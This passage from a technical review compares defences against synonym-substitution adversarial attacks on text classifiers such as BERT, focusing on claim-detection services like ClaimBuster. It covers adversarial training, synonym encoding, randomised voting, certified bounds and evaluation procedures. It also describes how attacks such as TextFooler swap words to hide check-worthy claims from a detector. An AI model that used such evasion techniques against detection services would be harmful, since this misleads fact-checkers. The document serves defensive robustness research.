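| ASCC, BERT, long film reviews | 16.4% → 70.2% | 92.2% → 77.5% |
| DNE, LSTM, long film reviews | 0.0% → 77.2% | 89.8% → 88.2% |
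| DNE, LSTM, AG's News | 9.8% → 89.5% | 92.5% → 91.9% |
| DNE, BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9% → 61.6% | 90.5% → 89.3% |

The most worrying result is that ASCC nearly tripled BERT's error rate on unaltered reviews, from 7.8% to 22.5%. Dong and colleagues discuss only the benefits of using ASCC with BERT. A claim detector that lost that much accuracy would do more harm to fact-checkers' daily work than an occasional attacker could. DNE lowered BERT's accuracy by only about a point, but it was not much better under attack than a simpler baseline that adds adversarial examples during training, which reached 58.2% under the same attack.

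Training an LSTM with ASCC on film reviews took about two hours on a consumer graphics card from 2016. With DNE, a service's main expense comes after training, because the model must run 16 times per sentence instead of once. That expense is considerable for an API with tens of millions of calls.

Dong and colleagues also compared the hull with the ball used in ClaimBuster's method. With an LSTM and the best of several radii, training on the ball reached 20.1% under the genetic attack, compared with 79.0% for ASCC. This supports the view that a ball is a poor match for a set of synonyms, but the comparison is biased towards the hull because ASCC and DNE both train on the same synonym lists that the attacker uses, while the ball method doesn't use a list. Li and colleagues object that a defender can't limit an attacker to a known list, and in their own comparison they don't let any defence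 see the attacker's list.

Unlike ClaimBuster's training, both methods also adjust the word vectors, so all the synonyms of a word can move together. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors ASCC had produced and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% using standard vectors.

### Robust training in misinformation detection

Apart from the organisers of the 2024 CheckThat! competition, few teams have tried any of this on misinformation.

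*Improving the Robustness of Rumor Detection Models with Metadata-Augmented Evasive Rumor Datasets* (2025), from a conference in December 2024, tested augmentation against rumours written to evade detection. These rumours lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 29.5%, and adding such examples to the training data raised it by up to 14.62%. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models, so augmentation may typically recover more or less than half of the loss. Evasive rumours are also a broader threat than synonym swaps, because the whole text resembles a genuine post.

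In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) trained models to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, using claims rewritten by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o converts each claim into a graph of who did what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. Some edits, such as adding a topic or a related event, are meant to keep the verdict, while others, such as adding "not", are meant to reverse it. GPT-4o then checks whether the original and rewritten claims entail or contradict each other as intended, and the method drops pairs that fail.

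Adding these claims to the training data improved a small version of GPT-4o by 7.1% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 3% on a set of altered claims. The GPT model also improved by 1.2% on the unaltered test claims. Dhole and colleagues corrected the 200 altered test claims by hand, but they made them from only 20 originals, using the same kinds of edit as in training. The gains may therefore be smaller on kinds of edit not used in training.

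A team that runs a claim detector could use this approach to defend against paraphrase, which no synonym list covers. The team would ask a language model to reword check-worthy sentences, keep the rewordings that still make a check-worthy claim, and train the detector on those it scores too low. As with word substitutions, the team would need to generate new rewordings after each round of training.

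### When the added label is wrong

All these methods assume that the original label still fits the altered text. Dhole and colleagues checked this for their rewrites. People agreed with the automatic label for 23 of 24 claims meant to keep their verdict, but for only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. If the training data had a similar error rate, most of its reversed claims were mislabeled.

Synonym swaps can cause the same problem. Jin and colleagues give an example from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not. If an attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the conclusion, retraining would add the altered pair with the old label and teach the model to infer that any kid is a girl.

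In a claim detector, wrong labels can change what the model learns from a word. Suppose "discussed" appears in 60 training sentences, 15 of them labeled check-worthy. An attack replaces "cut" with "discussed" in 40 check-worthy sentences, and the program adds them to the training data with the same label. Now 55 of the 100 sentences with "discussed" are labeled check-worthy, so the detector treats the word as evidence for a high score and starts flagging remarks like "We discussed it over dinner". The detector can also learn to miss real claims if an attack changes "I discussed the budget" to "I cut the budget" and the program keeps the label "not check-worthy".

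Yoo and Qi found signs of this when they replaced A2T's synonym source with a masked language model, whose suggestions more often change the meaning. BERT's ordinary accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.8% on short reviews, where the version with counter-fitted vectors had raised it slightly, and from 90.3% to 87.9% on sentence pairs. RoBERTa, though more accurate than BERT, also appeared easier to fool with the masked model's substitutions. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa often classified the altered text correctly and that the attack counted these answers as errors.

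The problem may get worse during training. As the model learns to handle fair substitutions, fewer of them succeed, so substitutions that change the correct label will make up a growing share of the successful attacks. The program then adds those examples to the training data. A team should therefore check samples from late rounds as well as early ones.

Adversarial training data is easier to filter for claim detection than for fact verification. Replacing "most" with "many" changes a sentence's meaning, which makes it an unfair test of an attack, but the new sentence is still correct training data if it is just as check-worthy. The filter only has to remove swaps that change the check-worthiness label, such as replacing "cut" with "discussed".

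Reviewing the synonym sets is the safeguard that takes the least work, since the program generates too many sentences for people to read. At A2T's rate of 20%, ClaimBuster's data would yield about 1,900 altered sentences per pass. The team could have coders label 200 of them without seeing the originals. The best coders in ClaimBuster's own project got 5% of the test sentences wrong, so a similar rate of disagreement would not be a concern. If the rate were 30%, each pass would add nearly 600 doubtful labels, and the team should correct the synonym sets before further training.

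## Defences that merge, randomise or bound the synonyms

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the swaps that an attack program found, but a better search may find others that still fool it. A team can instead change what the classifier reads, so that a swap makes little difference, or calculate how far any permitted swap could move the score. Some of these methods provide a proof that no permitted swap in a given text can change the classifier's answer, which is called certified robustness.

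### One code for each group of synonyms

The most direct defence makes the classifier treat two synonyms as the same word. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) does this with an encoder that rewrites every text before classification. To build the encoder, a program goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest and looks up to ten close neighbours of each word in a counter-fitted table. If any neighbour already has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the word's code to any neighbours that still lack one.

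In the toy example, the method might encode "trimmed" as "cut" and "financing" as "funding". The classifier would then receive the attacker's sentence as "The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries" and give it the original score of 0.81. The classifier runs only once per request. Swaps within a group provably cannot change the score, because the classifier receives the same input each time.

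The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after Synonym Encoding, with the attacks run on 200 texts from each collection.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Under PWWS | Under a genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 92.3% → 89.5% | 40.7% → 89.3% | 40.7% → 89.3% |
| AG's News | 94.6% → 94.1% | 68.0% → 88.5% | 58.5% → 88.5% |
| Yahoo questions | 77.7% → 76.2% | 34.3% → 66.8% | 15.7% → 66.4% |

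As with training on mixtures of synonyms, these results make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks and the defence used the same kind of synonym table. A swap can still work only if the two words are in different groups. For example, if "trimmed" is close to both "cut" and "decorated", it can share a code with only one of them.

Larger groups leave fewer boundaries between words, but they also erase differences in meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered merging each word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Synonym Encoding avoids merging on that scale because it never joins two groups that already have codes.

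Smaller groups can still erase distinctions that a claim detector needs, such as tense. Counter-fitted tables often place different forms of a word close together, so "reduced" and "reduces" might share a code. "Our budget reduced the deficit" is a claim about the past, but "Our budget reduces the deficit", in a speech about next year's plans, is closer to a promise, which ClaimBuster's definitions count as non-factual. Encoding would make the two sentences identical, so the detector couldn't score both correctly. Merging "deficit" with "debt" would affect the detector less, since claims about either are check-worthy, but it would cause errors in a component that matches claims to past fact-checks.

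To answer this kind of objection, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary words, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But a news item contains many clues to its topic, while the tense of one verb can decide whether a short sentence makes a factual claim. A team using this defence should keep separate codes for tenses, hedges and quantities.

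### Reading a random version

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, consider fixed codes too restrictive. Each time a sentence is used in training, their program chooses what share of its words to replace, picks the words at random and replaces each with a random synonym. This gives the model a different version in every pass without enlarging the training set. The service then does the same to each sentence it receives, so the classifier never processes the attacker's exact wording.

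Under the PWWS attack, this defence raised a convolutional network's accuracy on long film reviews from 13.5% to 81.2% without reducing its accuracy on unaltered text. It raised an LSTM's accuracy on AG's News from 63.0% to 84.2%. Wang and Wang did not test a transformer. For the convolutional network on AG's News, they report 89.9% against 67.6% for Synonym Encoding, but they copied the second figure from an early version of the Synonym Encoding paper. The revised version gives 80.5%.

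Random answers are awkward for a public service because the same claim might score 0.97 in the morning and 0.94 in the afternoon, moving it from above a top-20 cutoff of 0.958 to below it. Randomness also complicates testing, since an unlucky draw can look like a successful attack and noise can make the search miss a swap that usually works. A tester should therefore send each altered sentence several times and average the scores, as a patient attacker would.

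### Voting over many copies

A service can reduce the noise by classifying many random copies of a sentence and returning the most common label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the copies by replacing each word with a random word from a set of related words. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) hides a share of the words instead. Its method, RanMASK, needs no synonym list, because hiding a word removes whatever the attacker put there.

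Suppose an attacker submits "The mayor trimmed financing for the city's libraries" and the service makes 100 copies, many of which no longer contain "trimmed" or "financing". If 83 copies get the label "check-worthy", the attack has failed, even though the submitted sentence alone would score only 0.38.

This defence requires more computation because the service must run the model on every copy. Li and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction on news items and 16 on long film reviews. At 100 copies, the 47 million API calls that ClaimBuster's own projects had made by 2020 would have required 4.7 billion runs of the model.

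Li and colleagues also tested how much of the protection comes from voting itself. They used BERT on news items to compare counting votes with averaging the model's raw outputs over the same copies. Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Under TextFooler, counting votes | Under TextFooler, averaging outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 78.6% | 31.8% |
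| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 68.6% | 21.5% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 47.9% | 37.9% |

TextFooler searches for swaps that lower the score a little. When nearly all the copies receive the same label, one swap leaves the share of votes almost unchanged, so the program detects no progress and abandons the word. Hiding 5% of the words can hardly disrupt an attack by itself, but with voting it appears to add almost 50 points. Most of that gain comes from concealing the score, which would help against an attacker who uses the API, but much less against one who trains a copy of the model and reads its raw outputs.

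Voting also works poorly for a ranking service. With 100 copies there are only 101 possible scores, and many strong claims would tie at 1.00. To rank them, the service would have to average the copies' scores, which would give the attacker back the signal that voting removes.

Heavy masking can also leave too few words to classify a short claim. Hiding 90% of a 44-word news item leaves about four words, which may be enough to recognise a sports story, but hiding 90% of a 20-word claim leaves only two. Even on news, *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK kept only 19.8% accuracy under another attack, MAYA.

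### Bounding the worst score

Every result so far depends on which attack the tester ran. Checking all the possible versions would settle the matter, but a sentence of 20 words with five options for each has

$$5^{20} \approx 95 \text{ trillion}$$

versions. At 1,000 per second, one sentence would take about 3,000 years. Limiting the attacker to four changed words leaves about 1.3 million versions, or 22 minutes per sentence, which is practical for a small sample. The long film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of $10^{31}$ versions each.

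Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain the classifier's scores for every substituted version of a text, without listing the versions. Jia and colleagues applied it to word substitution in 2019. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied it to character changes as well as synonyms.

For each word, the method first finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the permitted options. In the earlier two-number example, "cut" is at (0, 0), "trimmed" at (−0.30, 0.17) and "reduced" at (0.02, 0.32). The box therefore runs from −0.30 to 0.02 in the first number and from 0 to 0.32 in the second.

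The box then goes through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights $a$ and adds a constant $b$. If the inputs lie between $\ell$ and $u$, the output must lie between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

$$\mu = a\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2}+b, \qquad r = |a|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2}$$

Suppose the toy detector is one such layer, with weights (4, −1) and a constant of 1.45, and outputs the gap $z_1 - z_0$. The centre of the box is (−0.14, 0.16), so $\mu$ is −0.56 − 0.16 + 1.45 = 0.73. The box extends 0.16 from its centre in each direction, so $r$ is 4 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.80. The gap must therefore lie between −0.07 and 1.53, and the score between 0.48 and 0.82.

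The lower limit is 0.48, so the method can't certify the sentence, even though the three real options all score above 0.5 (0.81, 0.52 and 0.77). The limit comes from the corner (−0.30, 0.32), where there is no word. In a deeper network, each layer takes the previous layer's ranges as its inputs, so the ranges become looser with each layer.

Jia and colleagues train the model to keep the bounds tight. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the bounds allow, and gradually widen the boxes during training. They also train a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the boxes fit the synonyms better. Without that layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

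With these methods, they proved that a convolutional network classified 74.2% of long film reviews correctly under every permitted substitution. A genetic attack left it with 75.0% accuracy, so its true accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions lies between the two. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. But ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. In a separate test by Wang, Jin and colleagues, interval bounds reduced an LSTM's ordinary accuracy on Yahoo questions from 71.6% to 51.2%.

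A claim detector built on BERT can't use the method in this form. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) explains that the interval grows exponentially with the number of layers and becomes too loose to be useful.

### The certificate that voting gives

Voting can also yield a proof of robustness, and it works for any model because it uses only the model's outputs. If the attacker replaces "cut" with "trimmed", SAFER draws its random words from the set for "trimmed" instead of the set for "cut". If each set has 100 words and they share 95, at most 5% of the votes can change.

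With several swaps, the overlaps multiply. Let $q_j$ be the smallest overlap between the set for word $j$ and the set for any of its permitted synonyms, and suppose that the attacker may change $R$ words. The share of votes for a label can then change by at most

$$q = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{R} q_j$$

where the product covers the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. With two labels, no permitted attack can change the answer if the winning label has more than $0.5 + q$ of the votes.

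With overlaps of 0.95, $q$ is 0.19 for four swaps, so the winning label needs more than 69% of the votes. For ten swaps it needs more than 90%. With overlaps of 0.90 and ten swaps, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. The service can only estimate the vote from a sample, so Ye and colleagues run the model 5,000 times per text and allow a 1% chance of a wrong certificate. The margin for sampling error raises the 69% requirement to about 71%.

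They certified 87.35% of long film reviews with BERT, even when the attacker could change every word. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, a convolutional network reached only 24.92%. Larger random sets overlap more but contain worse synonyms. With a convolutional network on film reviews, increasing the maximum set size from 20 words to 100 raised certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%. At 1,000 words, ordinary accuracy fell from about 88% to 67.54%.

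RanMASK's certificate rests on copies in which every altered word is hidden, because these are identical to copies of the original. Suppose an attacker changes four words in a 20-word sentence and each copy shows only two words. The probability that neither visible word is altered is

$$\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19} \approx 0.63$$

At most 37% of the votes can change, so a label that wins more than 87% of them is safe. If each copy shows ten words, the probability that it shows none of the changed words falls to about 4%, and this simple calculation guarantees nothing. Tests in *MaskPure* (2024) show the same trade-off on AG's News. With 40% of the words hidden, RanMASK had 96.2% accuracy and could typically certify a text against one changed word. With 90% hidden, it had 91.1% accuracy and could typically certify a text against five.

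Zeng and colleagues could certify just over half of the single sentences they tested from film reviews against any two changed words. The threat model for a claim-detection API allows four changes in a 20-word sentence, so this guarantee would be too weak for many claims.

### What the proofs cover

Li and colleagues measured 39.5% accuracy for SAFER with BERT on long film reviews under TextFooler, even though they let the attacker change only a tenth of the words. That figure and SAFER's 87.35% can both be correct, because the certificate covers only the synonyms in Ye and colleagues' table, and Li and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a different source. They also averaged outputs instead of counting votes. When they let SAFER use the attacker's synonyms on news items, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

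Interval bounds have the same limitation. If "pared" is missing from the set for "cut", neither proof rules out an attack that uses it. RanMASK's certificate allows any replacement word but limits how many words can change. None of these proofs establishes that a replacement is fair. If the set for "cut" includes "discussed", a certificate may guarantee that the detector mislabels "The mayor discussed funding for the city's libraries".

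Certified figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on long film reviews for its own method, CISS, 7.2% ahead of the next best method it tested. The 76.45% is well below the 87.35% that SAFER's developers reported two years earlier, presumably because the substitution rules or the models differed.

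A certificate for a label doesn't protect a sentence's rank, which is a further problem for a ranking service. The overlap bound allows the average score over SAFER's copies to fall by up to $q$. With $q$ at 0.19, a claim with an average of 0.97 could fall to 0.78, far below a cutoff of 0.958, and still keep its certificate. Interval bounds are more useful here because they give a lowest possible score that the team can compare directly with the cutoff.

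*RobustMask* (2025) uses randomly masked copies to certify models that rank texts. There seem to be no published certificates from 2025 or 2026 for word substitution in large language models that are comparable to the BERT results. Voting would work with a large language model in principle, but running it 5,000 times per text would take a lot of computation.

### Flagging altered sentences

A detector of altered text leaves the classifier unchanged and checks the input for signs of tampering. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, build on the observation that a successful attack often depends on the combined effect of several word swaps. They used TextFooler to alter 1,000 news items that a convolutional network had classified correctly. Hiding 40% of the words at random restored the correct classification for about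 half of the altered texts.

The RS&V detector makes 25 copies of a text, replaces many of the words in each with random synonyms, and adds up the model's outputs for the copies. If the combined label differs from the label for the submitted text, RS&V flags the text and returns the combined label. The toy sentence with "trimmed financing" scores 0.38 when classified directly. If the combined label from its copies is "check-worthy", the service flags the sentence and corrects the label.

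Wang, Xiong and He report that RS&V outperformed two earlier detectors, DISP and FGWS, even when the attacker could also target the detector. DISP trains one network to spot altered words and another to reconstruct the originals. FGWS replaces rare words with their most common synonyms.

They measured detection by F1 and by accuracy after correction, neither of which is a false-alarm rate. Their masking experiment gives a rough idea of that rate for a cruder method. With 40% of the words hidden, the network misclassified at most just under 10% of the unaltered news items, so a detector that relied on one masked copy would raise false alarms on up to a tenth of ordinary texts. Voting over synonyms should do better, but a team needs to measure the rate on its own sentences.

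Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 sentences a service scores in a day are altered, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Fact-checkers would see about 109 flagged sentences, about 100 of them unaltered. Rejecting them all would do more damage than the attack. Ranking each flagged sentence by the higher of its two scores would be safer, because a false alarm would then only take up a little reading time.

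RS&V would also miss an attack that lowers a claim's score from 0.97 to 0.955, because the label stays the same. A ranking service could instead flag any sentence whose copies score well above the submitted wording, with a threshold set on unaltered sentences.

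## Measuring robustness gained against accuracy lost

Developers usually test a defence on their own data and with attacks they chose, so published figures rarely show which defence a claim-detection team should use. The team has to test the candidates under the same conditions, alongside a detector with ordinary training, and measure how much each defence lowers accuracy on unaltered text.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

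Suppose a detector labels 900 of 1,000 test sentences correctly. After an attacker has tried to alter each one, it is still right about 270. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its accuracy under attack is 27%. The attack turned 630 of the 900 correct answers into errors, so its success rate is 70%. The three figures are linked:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{ordinary accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

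Some papers use a different denominator. *S-GBT* (2026) measures accuracy under attack only on texts the model classified correctly beforehand. By that method, this detector's accuracy under attack would be 270/900, or 30%.

The attack's success rate alone can favour the worse of two detectors. If a defended detector is right about 800 sentences before the attack and 256 after it, the success rate is 68%. That is lower than the undefended detector's 70%, even though the defended detector is right about fewer sentences both before and after the attack.

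A team whose service ranks claims can also count ranking errors. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, do this for search engines and for models that rate chatbot answers. For most of their attacks, success means that an altered bad text outscores a good one. For a claim detector, the equivalent would be a trivial remark that outscores a check-worthy claim, or a claim that falls out of the day's top 20.

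### A procedure for comparing defences

1. Split the data by debate, not by sentence, because politicians repeat themselves and near-copies of a claim could end up in both training and test data. Keep every altered sentence in the same part as its original. Choose all settings on a development set and use the test set only at the end.
2. Train each defence, and an ordinary model, from at least five random starting points with the same number of passes. If a defence adds altered sentences, train a further control on the same number of extra unaltered ones.
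3. Attack every trained model afresh with several methods, such as beam search, a label-only attack and an attack adapted to the defence. Test rewriting by a language model separately.
4. Give each attack the same synonym sets, word limit and query limit against every model. Then repeat the test with synonyms from a source that no defence used in training.
5. Count only the successes that pass the checks on meaning, and treat a sentence as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it.
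6. Report ordinary precision and recall, the quality of the top 20, and the results under attack for hidden claims and inflated remarks separately. Give the spread between training runs as well as the average.

Unequal limits can make attacks hard to compare. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), one classifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 44.3% under the A2T attack, 27.6% under BAE and 5.8% under the genetic attack GAversary. A2T made about 16 queries per text, BAE 59 and GAversary 92. GAversary also changed 21% of the words, compared with about 13% for each of the others. The lower accuracy under GAversary therefore reflects more queries and looser limits on word changes, as well as a better search.

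A low query limit can also make a defence look too strong, as Tamber and colleagues report. Their own attacks could score up to 256 candidates per step for as many as 512 steps. A team should plot accuracy under attack against the number of queries to see whether the defence stops the attacker or only slows the search.

The control in step 2 separates the effect of the alterations from that of extra training. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) used such a control to test training against inserted sentences, character noise and other alterations. Ordinary accuracy was between 0 and 1.9 points lower than the control's, depending on the alterations. Every 95% interval included zero, but the one for the largest loss ran from −4.6 to +0.5 points, so the results don't rule out a loss that would matter to a newsroom.

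Detecting a loss of one percentage point in accuracy takes a large test set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test sentences, an ordinary detector classifies about 35 correctly that a defended one gets wrong, and the defended one classifies about 25 correctly that the ordinary one gets wrong. The defended detector loses one point, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 0.5 points to a loss of 2.5. With the same rates on all 9,674 of ClaimBuster's debate sentences, the interval would run from a loss of about 0.5 points to a loss of 1.5. Attacks are slow to run, so the team may have to measure accuracy under attack on a sample, but it should measure ordinary accuracy on every test sentence it has.

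### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Li and colleagues came close to this procedure in 2021. They trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked each version with TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger, the last of which can misspell words as well as replace them. All three attacks had the same limits on word changes, and an altered text had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average news item. They measured ordinary accuracy on the full test sets.

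The attackers took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, while any defence that needed a synonym list drew it from ordinary GloVe vectors.

The table gives the change in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, and the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. The lowest accuracy matters most because an attacker can choose which attack to use.

| Defence | News, ordinary accuracy | News, worst attack | Long reviews, ordinary accuracy | Long reviews, worst attack |
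|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| FreeLB++ | +0.6 | 41.8% | +1.1 | 39.9% |
| Added adversarial examples | −0.1 | 38.6% | −0.2 | 7.4% |
| RanMASK | −2.8 | 37.9% | +0.2 | 18.0% |
| MixADA (blends of added examples) | −0.2 | 36.4% | −0.2 | 7.6% |
| SAFER | −0.2 | 31.8% | −0.6 | 38.5% |
| InfoBERT | +0.6 | 31.8% | −0.1 | 11.3% |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | 31.6% | +0.9 | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | +0.3 | 31.0% | +0.9 | 19.2% |
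| DNE | −0.6 | 28.2% | −1.7 | 26.5% |
| ASCC | −2.2 | 28.2% | −4.3 | 11.0% |
| PGD | +0.2 | 24.8% | +1.1 | 18.9% |

FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues developed, came first on both datasets and had higher ordinary accuracy than the undefended model. The ranking of the other defences depended heavily on the dataset. Adding adversarial examples came second on news and last on reviews, even though this defence used advance knowledge of the attack. The news results are probably the better guide for a claim detector, because the news items were much shorter than the reviews, but two datasets are too few to settle which defence is best.

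Li and colleagues' comparison leaves out some of the steps above, such as human checks on meaning. They also report a single figure for each defence, with no spread between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point in ordinary accuracy could be due to chance.

### Comparisons from 2025

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared ten defences on six datasets and attacked the whole test set each time. One dataset labels sentences as subjective or objective, which is closer to claim detection than sorting news by topic, although it doesn't involve judging what is worth checking. Their own defence, PURE, removes the strongest shared direction from the vectors of each sentence's tokens. The table shows accuracy before and after a TextFooler attack for some of the defences.

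| Defence | Subjectivity, ordinary | Subjectivity, TextFooler | Short film reviews, ordinary | Short film reviews, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 25.3% | 85.6% | 5.4% |
| FreeLB | 97.5% | 44.4% | 86.3% | 7.3% |
| PGD | 97.2% | 46.9% | 85.2% | 11.4% |
| TA-VAT | 97.1% | 50.3% | 84.9% | 11.8% |
| SAFER | 97.3% | 32.9% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| DNE | 95.8% | 48.5% | 82.5% | 7.0% |
| PURE | 96.8% | 67.9% | 85.6% | 25.9% |

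The subjectivity results are encouraging. Adversarial training on word vectors, the family of methods that includes ClaimBuster's, nearly doubled accuracy under attack and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered text. It made little difference on short film reviews. These figures aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues because TextFooler ran with its default settings, which don't limit the share of words changed.

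PURE did much better than the other defences here, but its benefit depended on the model. With the newer language model Qwen2.5, on another set of film-review sentences, the basic version raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and ordinary accuracy fell by two percentage points. A team that no longer uses BERT can't assume that BERT results apply to its current model.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report the most striking figure. Their method, GBM, penalises a network's sensitivity to its inputs during training. With BERT on long film reviews, they report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 92.1% on unaltered text. Most of the figures for other defences in the same table match those Li and colleagues published in 2021, apart from small rounding differences. But Bouri and Saoud attacked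 500 texts with TextFooler's default settings, without Li and colleagues' cap on changed words. The table therefore doesn't show how GBM compares with FreeLB++ under equal conditions, and such a small loss under attack needs an independent test.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness may be at odds with accuracy* gives a theoretical argument that making a classifier more robust unavoidably lowers its accuracy, because some clues that help it on ordinary inputs are easy for an attacker to change. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites this paper among other work on the trade-off.

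A hypothetical detector can use two kinds of clue. The first is whether the sentence contains a number, which gives the right label 85% of the time and which the attacker can't change. The second is a set of eleven word choices, each of which independently points to the right label 70% of the time. A majority vote of the eleven words is right 92% of the time, so ordinary training would favor it over the number alone. But if the attacker can reverse four of the word clues, the vote is still right only when at least ten of the eleven were right before the attack, which happens 11% of the time. A detector that uses only the number stays at 85%. In this example, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by seven percentage points.

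How much accuracy a model loses when it is made robust depends on what it has learned. A fact-checker who reads a sentence understands the claim, and fair synonyms don't change her answer. If each sentence and all its permitted versions have the same correct label, a detector that gave them all that label would be both accurate and robust. Robustness to synonym substitution therefore doesn't inherently require losing accuracy. The loss comes from limited data, an imperfect training method or a synonym list that allows bad substitutions, such as "discussed" for "cut".

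Bouri and Saoud tested four earlier text defences on two datasets and two types of network, and every defence lowered ordinary accuracy in every combination. Interval bounds lowered it by 8 to 20 points, ASCC by 3.6 to 4.9, Synonym Encoding by just over 2, and ATFL by 0.1 to 4.7. The data and networks were the same, so the size of the loss depends on the method.

FreeLB raised ordinary accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points on all six datasets that Wang, Xiao and colleagues used, and it raised accuracy under all three attacks on each dataset. DNE lowered ordinary accuracy on all six. On short film reviews, it lost 3.2 points of ordinary accuracy and gained less than two points under TextFooler. PURE raised accuracy under attack far more than FreeLB did, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on five of the datasets, by up to 3.5 points.

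Tamber and colleagues also report that a combination of adversarial training methods improved both robustness and ordinary performance. Part of that result follows from how they chose the training strength, because they kept only settings that had a lower loss on development data than ordinary training. The result shows that some settings improve both, but it doesn't show how much more robustness a team could gain by giving up some ordinary performance.

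Mild adversarial training can improve both robustness and accuracy, probably because it reduces overfitting, as it seems to have done for ClaimBuster. Larger gains in robustness have often come with a loss of accuracy, though FreeLB++ is an exception. A team should train each defence at several strengths, plot ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack, and discard any setting that another setting beats on both measures.

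### What one percentage point costs a newsroom

Small losses in accuracy matter in claim detection because check-worthy sentences are rare in real debates. The 2019 CheckThat! test set has 136 check-worthy sentences among 7,079. If a defence raises the detector's false-positive rate by one percentage point, fact-checkers get about 69 more false alarms from the other 6,943 sentences.

Suppose a detector catches 93 of the 136 claims and wrongly flags 139 of the other sentences, a false-positive rate of 2%. Its precision is 93/232, or 0.40. At a rate of 3%, it wrongly flags 208 sentences and its precision falls to 0.31. The fact-checkers then have to read 301 sentences instead of 232 to find the same 93 claims.

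Overall accuracy hides this problem. A detector that flagged nothing would be 98.1% accurate on these transcripts but would miss every check-worthy sentence. A one-point loss of accuracy means about 71 more errors. These would waste some reading time if they were all false alarms, but if they were all missed claims, they would make up more than half of the check-worthy sentences.

F1 doesn't fully describe what a newsroom receives either. Meng and colleagues trained two detectors on ClaimBuster's data and tested them on the 2019 transcripts. The adversarially trained BERT model had a higher F1 on check-worthy sentences than the support vector machine (0.136 against 0.119), but it placed slightly fewer of them in the top 20, an average of 2.6 compared with 2.9. That difference could be due to chance, but a team that sends out a top-20 list should still measure how many check-worthy sentences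 the list contains.

Whether a defence is worth its cost also depends on how often people attack. Let $a$ be the share of sentences that someone alters, $c$ the loss of ordinary accuracy and $g$ the gain under attack. The defence raises overall accuracy only if

$$a\,g>(1-a)\,c$$

If a defence lowers accuracy by one point on ordinary sentences and raises it by 20 points on attacked ones, it prevents more errors than it causes only when attackers alter more than 4.8% of all sentences. If they alter 10 of the 5,000 sentences that a service scores in a day, the defence is worthwhile only if an error on an attacked sentence does about 25 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is possible, because people are most likely to hide the claims that would embarrass them. But such a high threshold is a strong reason to prefer a defence that does not lower accuracy on ordinary sentences, even if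 another one resists attacks somewhat better.

### Defences tuned to one synonym list

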